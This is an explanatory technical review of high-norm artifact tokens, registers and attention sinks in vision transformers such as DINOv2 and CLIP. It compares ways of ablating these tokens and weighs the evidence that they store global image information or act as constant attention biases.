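# Ablating high-norm artifact tokens and registers in vision transformers

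## Patch tokens, registers and the ways of removing them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which they exchange information. In many large ViTs, a few of these vectors grow far larger than the rest partway through the stack. They usually belong to plain background such as sky or wall, but most of the other vectors attend to them. As a result, attention maps, which people use to see which parts of an image influence a model, show bright specks in empty areas.

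Since 2023, researchers have blanked out high-norm artifact tokens, hidden them, swapped them for others, moved them out of the image patches, and trained models in which they never arise among the patches. They still disagree about what these tokens do. Some think they store information about the whole image, others that they supply a constant to the attention layers, and others that they are a symptom of a wider reliance on background. Much of the evidence depends on what the experimenter did to the token, which depends on how the network is built.

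### How a vision transformer processes an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image gives a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches when P is 14, and 196 patches when P is 16. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of D numbers, the patch token. The model also puts a [CLS] token at the front of the sequence. This token starts from a learned value instead of from pixels, and its final state represents the whole image. The model adds a position embedding to every token because the later layers would otherwise have no information about where each patch came from.

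The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks. The Base size has 12 blocks and D = 768, Large has 24 and 1,024, and Huge has 32 and 1,280. A name such as ViT-L/14 means the Large size with 14-pixel patches. Each block updates the tokens z in two steps:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

Each block adds its output to a token's running total, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting the token. A very large number that one block adds therefore stays in the total until a later block cancels it.

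Attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. Each token produces a query q, a key k and a value v, all by linear maps. Token i compares its query with every key, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and o, the output for token i, is a weighted average of all the value vectors. A block runs several of these attention heads in parallel (16 in ViT-L) and combines their outputs.

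Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a token must distribute its full attention even when its query matches nothing in the image. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks, which are tokens that have little content of their own but receive a large share of the attention from all tokens. The sink is typically the first token of the text in language models and a background patch in vision transformers.

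The other half of a block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), applies a linear layer, a nonlinearity and a second linear layer to each token separately. The units between the two linear layers are its neurons.

LN in the formula is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The attention step therefore receives mostly a token's direction, not its length, even when the token is ten times as long as its neighbours. When a few massive activations account for nearly all of a token's length, they also largely determine its direction.

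### What an outlier token looks like

Later work mostly starts from the description of DINOv2 ViT-g in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023). Darcet and colleagues measured the norm, or vector length, of each patch token at the output of this model, which has 40 blocks and 1.1 billion parameters. Most patch tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but a separate group had norms roughly ten times the usual size. They set the cutoff between the groups at 150, and 2.37% of the patch tokens exceeded it, which would be about six in an image of 256 patches.

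The high-norm outlier tokens became distinct from the other patch tokens around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, from Tiny to giant, only the largest three had them.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the first linear map, before any attention. The patches that later became outliers looked very much like their neighbours, as patches of plain background do. Outliers were also more common towards the edge of the picture, which Darcet and colleagues attributed to photographers tending to place the subject in the middle. At some grid positions, more than 20% of the tokens had a high norm. In the official DINOv2 model, the outliers also fell in vertical stripes. Darcet and colleagues traced these to code that shrank the position embeddings from a 16 × 16 grid to a 7 × 7 grid without smoothing.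 The stripes went away when they added smoothing.

The link between outlier patches and repetitive background has been replicated. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found that outlier patches in DINOv2 ViT-g were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in low-information areas, and saw a similar pattern in two smaller models from other families.

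Model size predicts outliers less well than the DINOv2 results suggest. Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in small supervised models and in OpenCLIP Base, where the norms were higher than in OpenCLIP Huge. Darcet and colleagues had already noticed them in Base models of other families and suspected that the training method plays a part. The original DINO has none. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports none in a Large masked autoencoder, a model trained to fill in hidden patches. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the problem as substantially more severe in SigLIP2, an image-and-text model, than in DINOv2.

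The cutoff of 150 is hand-picked and does not carry over from one model to the next. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. In that model, the outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, and [CLS] attends heavily to them immediately afterwards. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead count the top 2% of norms in each model. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) uses the top 2.37% at layer 8 of DINOv2-small, the rate that Darcet and colleagues measured in the giant model.

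A percentile threshold labels some tokens as outliers even when a model has none. Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers in DINOv2-small, and Baxevanakis and colleagues also treat it as a model without them. The tokens that Varma and colleagues label as outliers may therefore be just the largest of the ordinary patches. If so, an experiment in which disturbing them does little harm would be weak evidence about the outliers in ViT-g.

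A large norm and a large share of attention also need not go together. In DINOv2 ViT-g the map of norms and the map of [CLS] attention look nearly identical, which is presumably why early work used "artifact" and "outlier" as synonyms. But in DINOv2 ViT-L, as Baxevanakis and colleagues point out, a token can dominate the attention map while its norm at the output is unremarkable. (They take the norm before the final layer normalisation, which would otherwise flatten most of the difference.)

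Lu and colleagues define sinks by attention. A token counts as a sink if [CLS] attends to it more than to itself, at layer 13 in CLIP ViT-L/14 or layer 20 in DINOv2 ViT-L/14. About two or three tokens per image become massive without intervention. Su and colleagues define a sink more generally, as a token whose total incoming attention exceeds the average by a large factor, for example 1,000. That example cannot apply to a ViT with 257 tokens, because each token's outgoing attention weights sum to one. The average token therefore receives a total of one, and no token can receive more than 257.

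### Registers and the models that have them

Darcet and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which was to train the model with extra tokens appended to the sequence after the patch embedding. These tokens, called trained registers, each have a learned starting value and no link to any part of the image. They pass through every block like the others, and the model discards them at the end. The idea came from work on machine translation, where similar tokens had served as a memory. In models trained this way, the patch tokens had no outliers left, and the high norms appeared in the registers instead. A single register was enough to clear the visible specks from the attention maps. Darcet and colleagues used four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

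Jiang and colleagues add an untrained token, called a test-time register, to a trained model. They move onto this token the neuron activations that would otherwise produce outliers among the patch tokens.

In a model without registers, an experimenter removes a patch token, which had its own image content before it became an outlier. If the model has registers, the experimenter removes one of those instead, and it never represented any part of the image.

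Most of the experiments use DINOv2, a model from Meta that learns without labels. A student network learns to match the output of a slowly changing teacher copy on different crops of the same image. Another training objective, iBOT, has the student predict the content of hidden patches. Meta has released versions with four registers and with none, so the two can be compared directly.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the recipe up to a 6.7-billion-parameter model with 40 blocks, 16-pixel patches and four registers, and distilled it into smaller versions. They also added a training phase called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those from an earlier stage of training. They added it because patch features deteriorated over long runs, with unrelated patches coming to resemble each other and patches drifting towards [CLS]. This happened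 even with registers in place and stable patch norms throughout training, so noisy patch features can have causes other than outlier tokens.

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together so that an image and its caption end up with similar vectors. OpenCLIP is an open replication of CLIP. DeiT-III is a recipe for training ordinary ViTs on labelled ImageNet photographs. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested OpenCLIP and DeiT-III only without trained registers, because no public versions with them were available.

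These names require some caution because one name can refer to quite different models. The "OpenCLIP" of Darcet and colleagues is a ViT-B/16 that they trained themselves on licensed Shutterstock images, and it classifies 59.9% of ImageNet correctly without task-specific training. The public ViT-B/16 that Jiang and colleagues used was trained on two billion web images and reaches 71.3%. Comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3 also requires caution because they differ in patch size, position encoding and training recipe.

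### Ways of removing a token

The bluntest method is zero-ablation, which replaces the token's whole vector with zeros. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, applied it to registers after every block, starting from block 1, so that their content could not build up again. Other tokens still attend to a zeroed token, because the layer's learned biases give it a key and a value. A register's normal vector is also far from zero, so later layers receive a kind of input they did not see in training. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from losing what the register held or from the unfamiliar replacement.

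Parodi and colleagues therefore tried three replacements that resemble real registers more closely. Mean-substitution replaces the register with its average vector at that layer, computed over 5,000 ImageNet images. This keeps what is constant across images and removes what varies. Matched noise uses a random vector drawn from a Gaussian with the register's mean and variance in each coordinate. Register shuffling gives each image the registers of other images in the same batch, with a fresh permutation at every layer, so the vectors are real but don't consistently come from the same image. The severity of this intervention depends on the batch, because similar images presumably have similar registers.

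Another option for outlier patches is to overwrite each one with a copy of a nearby normal token. Lu and colleagues do this in the last layers of CLIP and DINOv2. They call this masking, although they also formally define masking as something else.

In that formal sense, masking sets the token's score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights scale up so that they again sum to one. Lu and colleagues set this against an operation they call sinking, which computes the softmax as usual and then drops the token's term from the sum. If T is the set of removed tokens, the two outputs are:

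$$o_i^{\text{sink}} = \sum_{j \notin T} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i^{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{1 - \sum_{j \in T} a_{ij}} \; o_i^{\text{sink}}$$

The only difference is the factor in front. It is about 1.05 for a token that receives 5% of the attention, which is too small to notice, and 2.5 for a token that receives 60%.

Both operations also have two versions. The first stops every token, including the removed one, from attending to the removed token. The second lets the removed token attend to itself, which leaves its own update intact and blocks only what it sends to other tokens.

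Varma and colleagues use a finer intervention that removes individual features from a token's vector. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, then set the five most active features to zero and decode the result. The autoencoders trained only on registers or only on outliers rebuilt their inputs poorly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the original vectors, so decoding alone would change the token considerably even if no features were removed.

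A small example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose a token attends to an outlier with weight 0.6 and to two ordinary patches with weights 0.3 and 0.1. Let the values be single numbers, 0.1 for the outlier and 1.0 and 2.0 for the patches. The output is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.56.

| What happens to the outlier | Resulting weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.56 |
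| Sinking | 0.6 (term dropped), 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Masking | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Mean-substitution (mean value 0.1, same key) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Overwriting with a copy of the first patch | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Zero-ablation | depends on the raw scores | between 0 and 1.25 |

In the last row, the effect of zeroing the token depends on the raw attention scores, so two models with identical attention maps could respond to zero-ablation in opposite ways. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so the same weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could come from scores that are all high or all low. Ignoring the learned shifts for simplicity, zeroing the token sets its score to 0. If the two patches have scores well above 0, the zeroed token gets almost no attention and the result approaches that of masking. If their scores are well below 0, the zeroed token gets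 nearly all the attention but contributes nothing, so the output drops towards 0.

"Removing a token" can therefore refer to several different experiments. Sinking measures what the outlier's value adds to the output, which here is 0.06, or about a tenth of the total. Masking removes that contribution and also amplifies the ordinary patches two and a half times. If accuracy collapses under masking, that alone doesn't show whether the model relied on something in the outlier or failed because the ordinary patches were amplified. Mean-substitution changes nothing here because the outlier's value happens to equal its average over many images. The outlier still affects the output, because it takes up 60% of the weight and so keeps the output at 0.56 instead of 1.25.

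### How the experiments score the damage

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model ranks the correct class highest. Experimenters measure it either with a linear probe on frozen features or, for CLIP models, "zero-shot", by checking which class name has the text vector closest to the image vector. Segmentation usually uses mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes. Depth estimation uses the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between predicted and true distances, where lower is better. Object discovery, in which an algorithm has to find objects without any labels, uses correct localisation (CorLoc), the share of images in which the proposed box overlaps a real object's box sufficiently, normally with an intersection over union of at least one half.

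Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the first result is a correct match, and how to interpret a score depends a good deal on the search. In a test by Lu and colleagues, the unmodified CLIP ViT-L/14 finds the photograph that belongs to a COCO caption 35.3% of the time. In a test by Parodi and colleagues, DINOv2-small correctly matches altered views of the same ImageNet images 99.7% of the time. That test is so easy that a model can suffer a fair amount of damage and still score well.

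## The view that outlier tokens store information about the whole image

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models, once trained for long enough, learn to recognise patches that add little to what neighbouring patches already contain, such as a patch of clear sky. In their account, the model discards the local content of these patches' tokens and uses the tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. If a model needs space for this, registers can provide it as extra tokens, without the loss of any patch's local content.

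### The probing experiments of 2023

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen output tokens of DINOv2 ViT-g. The first two probes tested for local information. One predicted a token's position in the grid and was exactly right for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of outliers, with an average error of 0.79 patches for normal tokens and 5.09 for outliers. The other reconstructed the pixels of the token's own patch, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for outliers. The higher error for outliers is striking because they mostly lie on smooth background, where pixels should be easiest to reconstruct.

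Both results may be flawed because Darcet and colleagues seem to have trained one probe per task on all patch tokens together. Only about 2% of those tokens are outliers, so the probe would mostly fit the normal ones. It might then do badly on the outliers, whose norms are ten times as large, even if they still contained the information. Also, 22.8% is far above chance, so the outliers have lost only some of their local content.

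Baxevanakis and colleagues found an even larger drop in position accuracy in the same model, from 45.5% to 7.6%. In OpenCLIP Base, however, the probe located outliers slightly more often than normal tokens (8.2% against 6.8%), although its average position error was larger for outliers. The pixel result was more consistent, with higher errors for outliers in all four plain vision transformers they tested.

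The last probe tested whether single tokens hold information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues picked one patch token at random from each image, either normal or outlier, and trained a logistic regression to predict the image's class from that token alone. Outlier tokens gave higher accuracy than normal tokens on all 14 datasets. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for seven of them.

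| Dataset | Normal patch | Outlier patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad categories) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000 mixed categories) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| CUB (bird species) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Cars (car models) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Aircraft (aircraft variants) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |

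On Aircraft, the random choice of token changed the scores by only about half a point, so it cannot explain a gap of 62 points.

### Why the gap is small on ImageNet and large on Aircraft

How fine the categories are probably explains part of this. After 40 layers of attention, even a patch of sky contains some trace of what else is in the picture. That may be enough for distinctions as coarse as aeroplane versus dog, which are all that CIFAR-10 and much of ImageNet require. Every picture in the Aircraft dataset shows an aeroplane, and the classifier has to distinguish variants by details that a random patch usually lacks. Outliers evidently contain much of that detail, as [CLS] does.

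But this can't be the whole explanation, because SUN and Places205 both test scene classification, yet the gap is 41 points on SUN and 2 points on Places205. Places205 and ImageNet stand out for their size. Aircraft has under 7,000 training images, while these two have more than a million each, enough for a linear probe to learn to use faint traces of the class in an ordinary patch.

The replication by Baxevanakis and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained on 200,000 ImageNet images, each containing at least one outlier. Outliers reached 68.3% accuracy, almost the same as in 2023, but normal patches fell to 50.0%, so the gap grew from 3 points to 18. The two experiments differ in other ways, and dataset size doesn't explain why an outlier matches [CLS] on SUN but trails it by 17 points on ImageNet. Still, the small ImageNet gap in 2023 seems to come at least partly from the protocol.

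Baxevanakis and colleagues also found gaps of about ten points in OpenCLIP Base and a medium-sized DeiT-III. In DINOv2-small, which has no real outliers, the gap was only 1.4 points, as expected if the effect is specific to outliers. The gap reversed in PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage. Image classification was less accurate from PVT's high-norm tokens than from its normal ones (63.5% against 69.3%), while a probe predicted the high-norm tokens' position perfectly. The finding therefore applies to plain vision transformers, but not to every network with high-norm tokens.

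### What the registers contain

When Darcet and colleagues trained a model with one register, the high norm and the global information both moved to the register. Classification accuracy on Aircraft was 73.3% using an outlier token from the model without registers and 71.1% using the register from the model with one. Normal patches gave about 15% in both models.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2 Base with four registers. Hundreds of features fired only on registers, and one fired only on [CLS]. The register features they inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style, rather than to particular objects.

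Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, tested whether registers add anything when all the patch tokens are already available. They used a linear probe to predict an image's average colour and measured R², the share of the variation that the probe explains. R² rose from 0.573 with all patch tokens to 0.663 with the registers added. Registers from other images gave no gain. Drexlin and colleagues point out that this shows what a linear probe can easily extract, and that the patches may contain the same information in a less accessible form.

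They also trained decoders to rebuild images from the frozen features, with and without registers, and scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of produced images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Including the registers lowered FID from 0.521 to 0.472 for DINOv2 and from 0.467 to 0.442 for DINOv3. Extra room to compute does not seem to explain the improvement, since in a smaller experiment five extra tokens with no image content lowered the score by only 0.03, while four real registers lowered it by 0.23. With a trained decoder and the patches held fixed, replacing an image's registers with the average registers raised the perceptual error from 0.104 to 0.129.

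So registers in these models do contain something specific to the image. It is less clear whether the tokens with high norms are the ones that contain it. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that, in image generators trained directly on pixels, probes did worst on the tokens with the highest norms, while tokens with moderate norms contained varied information about the image. The tokens that store information may therefore not be the ones with extreme norms, at least in that kind of model.

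### Putting register content to work

If registers contain useful information, other systems should be able to use it. In *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025), Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues trained a linear ImageNet classifier on [CLS] joined with the average of the four registers, instead of the usual average of the patches. They tested both versions on images unlike the training set. For DINOv2 ViT-g, using the registers raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, and from 62.9% to 64.4% on sketches. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 87.1% to 86.6%. The Large and Base models showed the same pattern.

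It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the registers, because both baselines that Yellapragada and colleagues compare against include the patch average, and neither uses [CLS] alone. Dropping the patches, which contain a lot of background, might account for some of the improvement. A classifier on registers alone generalised worse.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, gave register content to a frozen image generator that builds a picture from a short sequence of tokens. They extracted a register-like vector from DINOv2 or OpenCLIP, matched it to the closest entry in the generator's vocabulary, and blended it into the first token. With DINOv2, the FID was 21.2 without an added vector, 20.5 with one from [CLS], and 20.1 with RegToken, their refined register. A plain test-time register made the FID slightly worse,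 at 21.5.

Hong and colleagues' most useful comparison was between hints taken from different images. RegToken scored 20.1 when taken from the same image, 20.6 from another image of the same class, and 21.1 from a random image, which is about as good as no hint. The benefit therefore depends on the hint's content. However, the differences are small, and an ablation in the same paper puts the full method at 20.3, so its lead over a trained register (20.4) may not be meaningful.

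*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further by using registers to carry information between images. The model reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from several photographs or video frames, each with 16 registers. In a quarter of the layers that connect the frames, only the registers can exchange information between frames, which they then pass on to the patches of their own frame. This restriction barely changed the error in the reconstructed points (0.073, against 0.071 with full attention everywhere). When all information between frames had to travel through registers, accuracy dropped to the level of the model's predecessor, VGGT, which was still a capable system.

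Wang and colleagues also fed the frozen registers to a model that controls a robot arm, and its average success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 97.1% to 98.5%. In another test, they fine-tuned VGGT-Ω to match videos with written descriptions, using only the registers as input to the matching step. The fine-tuned model picked the right description out of 100 for 76.8% of the videos. Because fine-tuning changed the whole model, this result is better evidence of what registers can learn to store than of what they stored before.

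### Decodable information and used information

The case for storage can be set out as a chain of claims:

1. Outliers arise on patches whose content the neighbouring patches largely repeat.
2. They contain less about their own patch than normal tokens do.
3. They contain more about the whole image.
4. Most other tokens attend to them, and so have the opportunity to read that content.
5. When a model has registers, the high norms and the global content both move there.
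6. Therefore the model uses these tokens to store, process and retrieve global information.

The evidence for the first five claims is good for DINOv2 and reasonable for some other plain vision transformers, but these claims don't establish the conclusion. A probe is a new classifier that an experimenter trains to detect something in a vector. If it succeeds, we know that a linear map can extract the information from the vector, but not whether any later layer of the model uses it.

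Other tokens receive a token's content only through its value vector. Suppose a probe reads the type of aircraft from one direction in the token, and W_V, the matrix that produces the value, maps that direction to zero. The probe would score well, yet no other token would ever receive the information. Darcet and colleagues saw a hint of something similar in OpenCLIP. The artifacts were plainly visible in the keys and queries but absent from the values, as though W_V filtered them out. (That concerns the part of the vector that makes a token an outlier, and its remaining content might still get through.)

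Global content could also build up without serving any purpose. A background patch with little content of its own might end up summarizing the image simply because it has been averaging the other tokens for 40 layers.

A similar doubt applies to most of the later work, because an image decoder or a robot controller is an added component that reads the registers, much like a probe. VGGT-Ω is different because its own layers depend on the information in the registers. However, Wang and colleagues designed it that way, so it shows that a model can use registers for this purpose, but not that DINOv2 learned to use outlier tokens the same way without being designed to.

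The most direct evidence among these studies that models use the information in these tokens comes from Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*. They took DINOv2 models with registers, let [CLS] draw on only the patches or only the registers in the last attention layer, and checked whether the restricted output placed the same images close together as the full output did. Patches alone reproduced this structure almost perfectly in the Small and Base models, but in the giant model registers alone came closer to it than patches did. A classifier trained on the full output also did poorly on the patch-only output of the two largest models.

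This suggests that large models read from their registers, but it doesn't quite show that they read information stored there. How strongly [CLS] attends to a register varies from image to image, so even a register with a constant value could make the output vary. The test also covers only one layer and excludes what [CLS] accumulated in earlier layers.

Lappe and Giese also answer the objection that these tokens look nearly the same for every image. In the giant model, the register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. A few massive activations produce almost all of that similarity. Layer normalisation, with its learned scale for each coordinate, shrinks these activations before the attention step, so the smaller coordinates can still pass on information specific to the image.

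### What should happen when the content is removed

If later layers use what these tokens store about an image, replacing it with content that isn't specific to that image should clearly hurt performance. Register shuffling and mean-substitution, which Parodi and colleagues tried, should therefore both do so. A fixed attention bias should also be unable to replace the tokens fully, because it is the same for every image.

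The damage should also follow the pattern of the probe results. It should be greater for aircraft variants or bird species than for CIFAR-10, and greater in ViT-L and ViT-g than in small models, where [CLS] gets most of its information from patches. Hiding an outlier should do the most damage before the other tokens have attended to it, and almost none afterwards.

Even if ablating these tokens did little damage, they could still store information about the whole image that is duplicated elsewhere in the model. Baxevanakis and colleagues added registers to a classifier that already had [CLS] and the patch average, and accuracy did not improve (84.9% with registers against 85.1% without, for DINOv2 Base). Drexlin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the registers from the patches, and its predictions worked much better in their decoder than average registers did, though not as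 well as the real ones. Duplication could explain why a model still works without the information in its registers, but then storage would not explain why it needs these tokens.

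## The view that outlier tokens act as constant attention biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave a different reason why a model might need its outlier tokens. In their account, a few huge coordinates turn the token into a constant, which attention heads use much like the bias b in a linear layer y = Wx + b. The token's information about the image would then not matter.

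The idea came from language models. Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short text, at most four of the about 40,000 activations in a layer's output qualify. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. When they set these activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

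Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in CLIP ViT-L and DINOv2 ViT-L, fewer than four in the image they show. These occupy the same feature dimensions in every image but lie on different patches, and their sizes varied little across 1,000 images. In DINOv2 ViT-L, they appear in the later layers and disappear before the last layer's output. This fits Baxevanakis and colleagues' finding that a token in that model can dominate the attention map while its output norm is unremarkable.

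### From large coordinates to a constant key and value

The argument starts with layer normalisation, which divides each token by its standard deviation. A massive activation almost entirely determines that standard deviation. Suppose a token has 1,024 coordinates, one equal to 200 and the rest scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The token's standard deviation is then about 6.3, so normalisation reduces the large coordinate to about 32 and a typical small one from 1 to 0.16. Two tokens that share this large coordinate but have unrelated small ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0.975. If the linear maps that follow treat all coordinates alike, the two tokens will also have nearly the same key and value.

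Next, Sun and colleagues split the attention output. If T is the set of outlier tokens, the output for token i is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in T} a_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \notin T} a_{ij} v_j$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was almost identical for every token of a text and very similar from one text to another.

Now suppose an image has one outlier, and its key k′ and value v′ are the same in every image. Writing out the softmax gives

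$$o_i = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}} \, v' + \sum_{j \notin T} e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}} \, v_j}{e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}} + \sum_{j \notin T} e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Nothing in this expression depends on what the outlier's patch shows. A head could produce the same output without any outlier if it had k′ and v′ as learned parameters, appended to the keys and values of the real tokens:

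$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V; k', v') = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

This is an explicit attention bias. Its practical advantage is that no patch has to give up its own content to provide the constant.

It helps to rewrite the output once more. Let α be the share of attention that token i gives to the outlier. Then

$$o_i = \alpha_i v' + (1 - \alpha_i)\, o_i^{\text{mask}}$$

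where the last term is the output with the outlier masked. In the earlier example, with α = 0.6, v′ = 0.1 and a masked output of 1.25, this gives 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.56, as before.

So only v′ is constant, while α depends on each token's query. DINOv2 doesn't need an outlier to add a fixed vector, because its value layers already have a learned bias, which passes into every output at full strength since attention weights sum to one. An outlier also lets each token reduce the contribution it receives from all the others. If v′ is close to zero, this reduction is the outlier's only effect. In their survey, Su and colleagues list this "no-op" explanation separately from the implicit attention bias, but algebraically it is a special case of that bias.

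The bias also varies between images with the number of outliers. With n identical outliers, the term for k′ counts n times. If three of them together take 60% of a token's attention, two would take only 50%. An explicit bias would remove this variation.

### Which kind of bias replaces the massive activations

Sun and colleagues tested the algebra by training small GPT-2 language models with different kinds of bias. When every head had a learned key k′ and value v′, massive activations never developed, and most of the attention went to the added pair, even in the first layer. Massive activations still developed when the model instead had an extra learnable token at the start of the text. Both variants performed as well as the standard model.

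Three other designs failed to prevent massive activations. One added a learned v′ directly to the attention output, with no key, so it could not reduce the attention given to other tokens. Another used the extra key-value pair but fixed both k′ and v′ at zero. The third added a learned coordinate to the queries and keys. The first failure fits the point about α, since adding a constant without changing the other attention weights was evidently not enough.

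The extra learnable token corresponds to a trained register. In DINOv2 ViT-g with four registers, Sun and colleagues found the massive activations only in register 3, which also received most of the attention from [CLS] in the last layer. They did not train a vision transformer with explicit biases, so the evidence that such biases prevent massive activations comes only from small language models.

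Later work on language models separates the constant from the attention it draws. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (2026) attributes the joint appearance of massive activations and attention sinks largely to normalising tokens before each attention and MLP step. It describes the activations as implicit parameters of the whole model and the sinks as a local adjustment of individual heads. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026), key and value biases can remove massive activations while largely preserving attention sinks. If this carries over to vision transformers, a model could lose its high-norm tokens and still have sinks.

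### Two activations in CLIP

In CLIP ViT-L, the massive activations first appear at layer 13. Sun and colleagues changed the two largest at that layer and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| Two largest activations at layer 13 | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.5 |
| Set to zero | 59.8 |
| Set to their means | 75.5 |

Each layer of this model has about 263,000 activations for a 224 × 224 image, and zeroing two of them lowers performance by 15.7 points. The storage view does not obviously predict this, because two numbers that barely change between images can hold very little information about any one image.

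The attention-bias view explains the drop by saying that, without its large coordinates, the token no longer has the key k′ that draws attention. But zeroing these coordinates also makes the small ones severalfold larger after normalisation (about sixfold in the example above), because the large ones had kept them small. Later layers then receive a token whose remaining content is much larger than in training. The drop could come from the lost sink, this amplified content, or both.

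The result for the means is cleaner, but it shows only that CLIP doesn't need the variation in the two large coordinates. The other coordinates of the same tokens kept their real values, so later layers could still use any image content there. This experiment therefore cannot rule out that the tokens also store information.

### Registers fixed to their averages

Sun and colleagues go further in their DINOv2 experiment by replacing whole tokens. In all four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, they replaced the four registers after every layer with their averages over 10,000 ImageNet training images. Each register then has the same key and value in a given head for every image. This makes the modified model exactly equivalent to a vision transformer with no registers and four explicit attention biases per head.

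| ImageNet accuracy (%) | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real registers | 81.9 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Registers fixed to their means | 81.7 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 87.0 |

The largest change, 0.2 points, is a net difference of about 100 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The result for ViT-g is the hardest to reconcile with the storage view. Lappe and Giese had found that [CLS] in this model depends heavily on the registers in the last layer, yet using averaged registers did not lower its accuracy. The two findings are compatible if [CLS] uses the registers mainly as a constant target for attention.

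How much we can conclude about [CLS] from this result depends on the classifier. Sun and colleagues list the backbones they used but do not name the classifier. Meta's linear classifier for DINOv2 takes [CLS] and the average of the patch tokens as input, and a larger version takes [CLS] from the last four layers plus the patch average. With a classifier of this kind, the patches could make up for something missing from [CLS], so the accuracy would not show that [CLS] on its own was undamaged. The main conclusion would still hold, because averaged registers can't pass image content to the patches either.

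ImageNet is also a lenient test, because the storage view predicts the most damage on finer categories, such as aircraft variants. Sun and colleagues did not test such categories or dense prediction.

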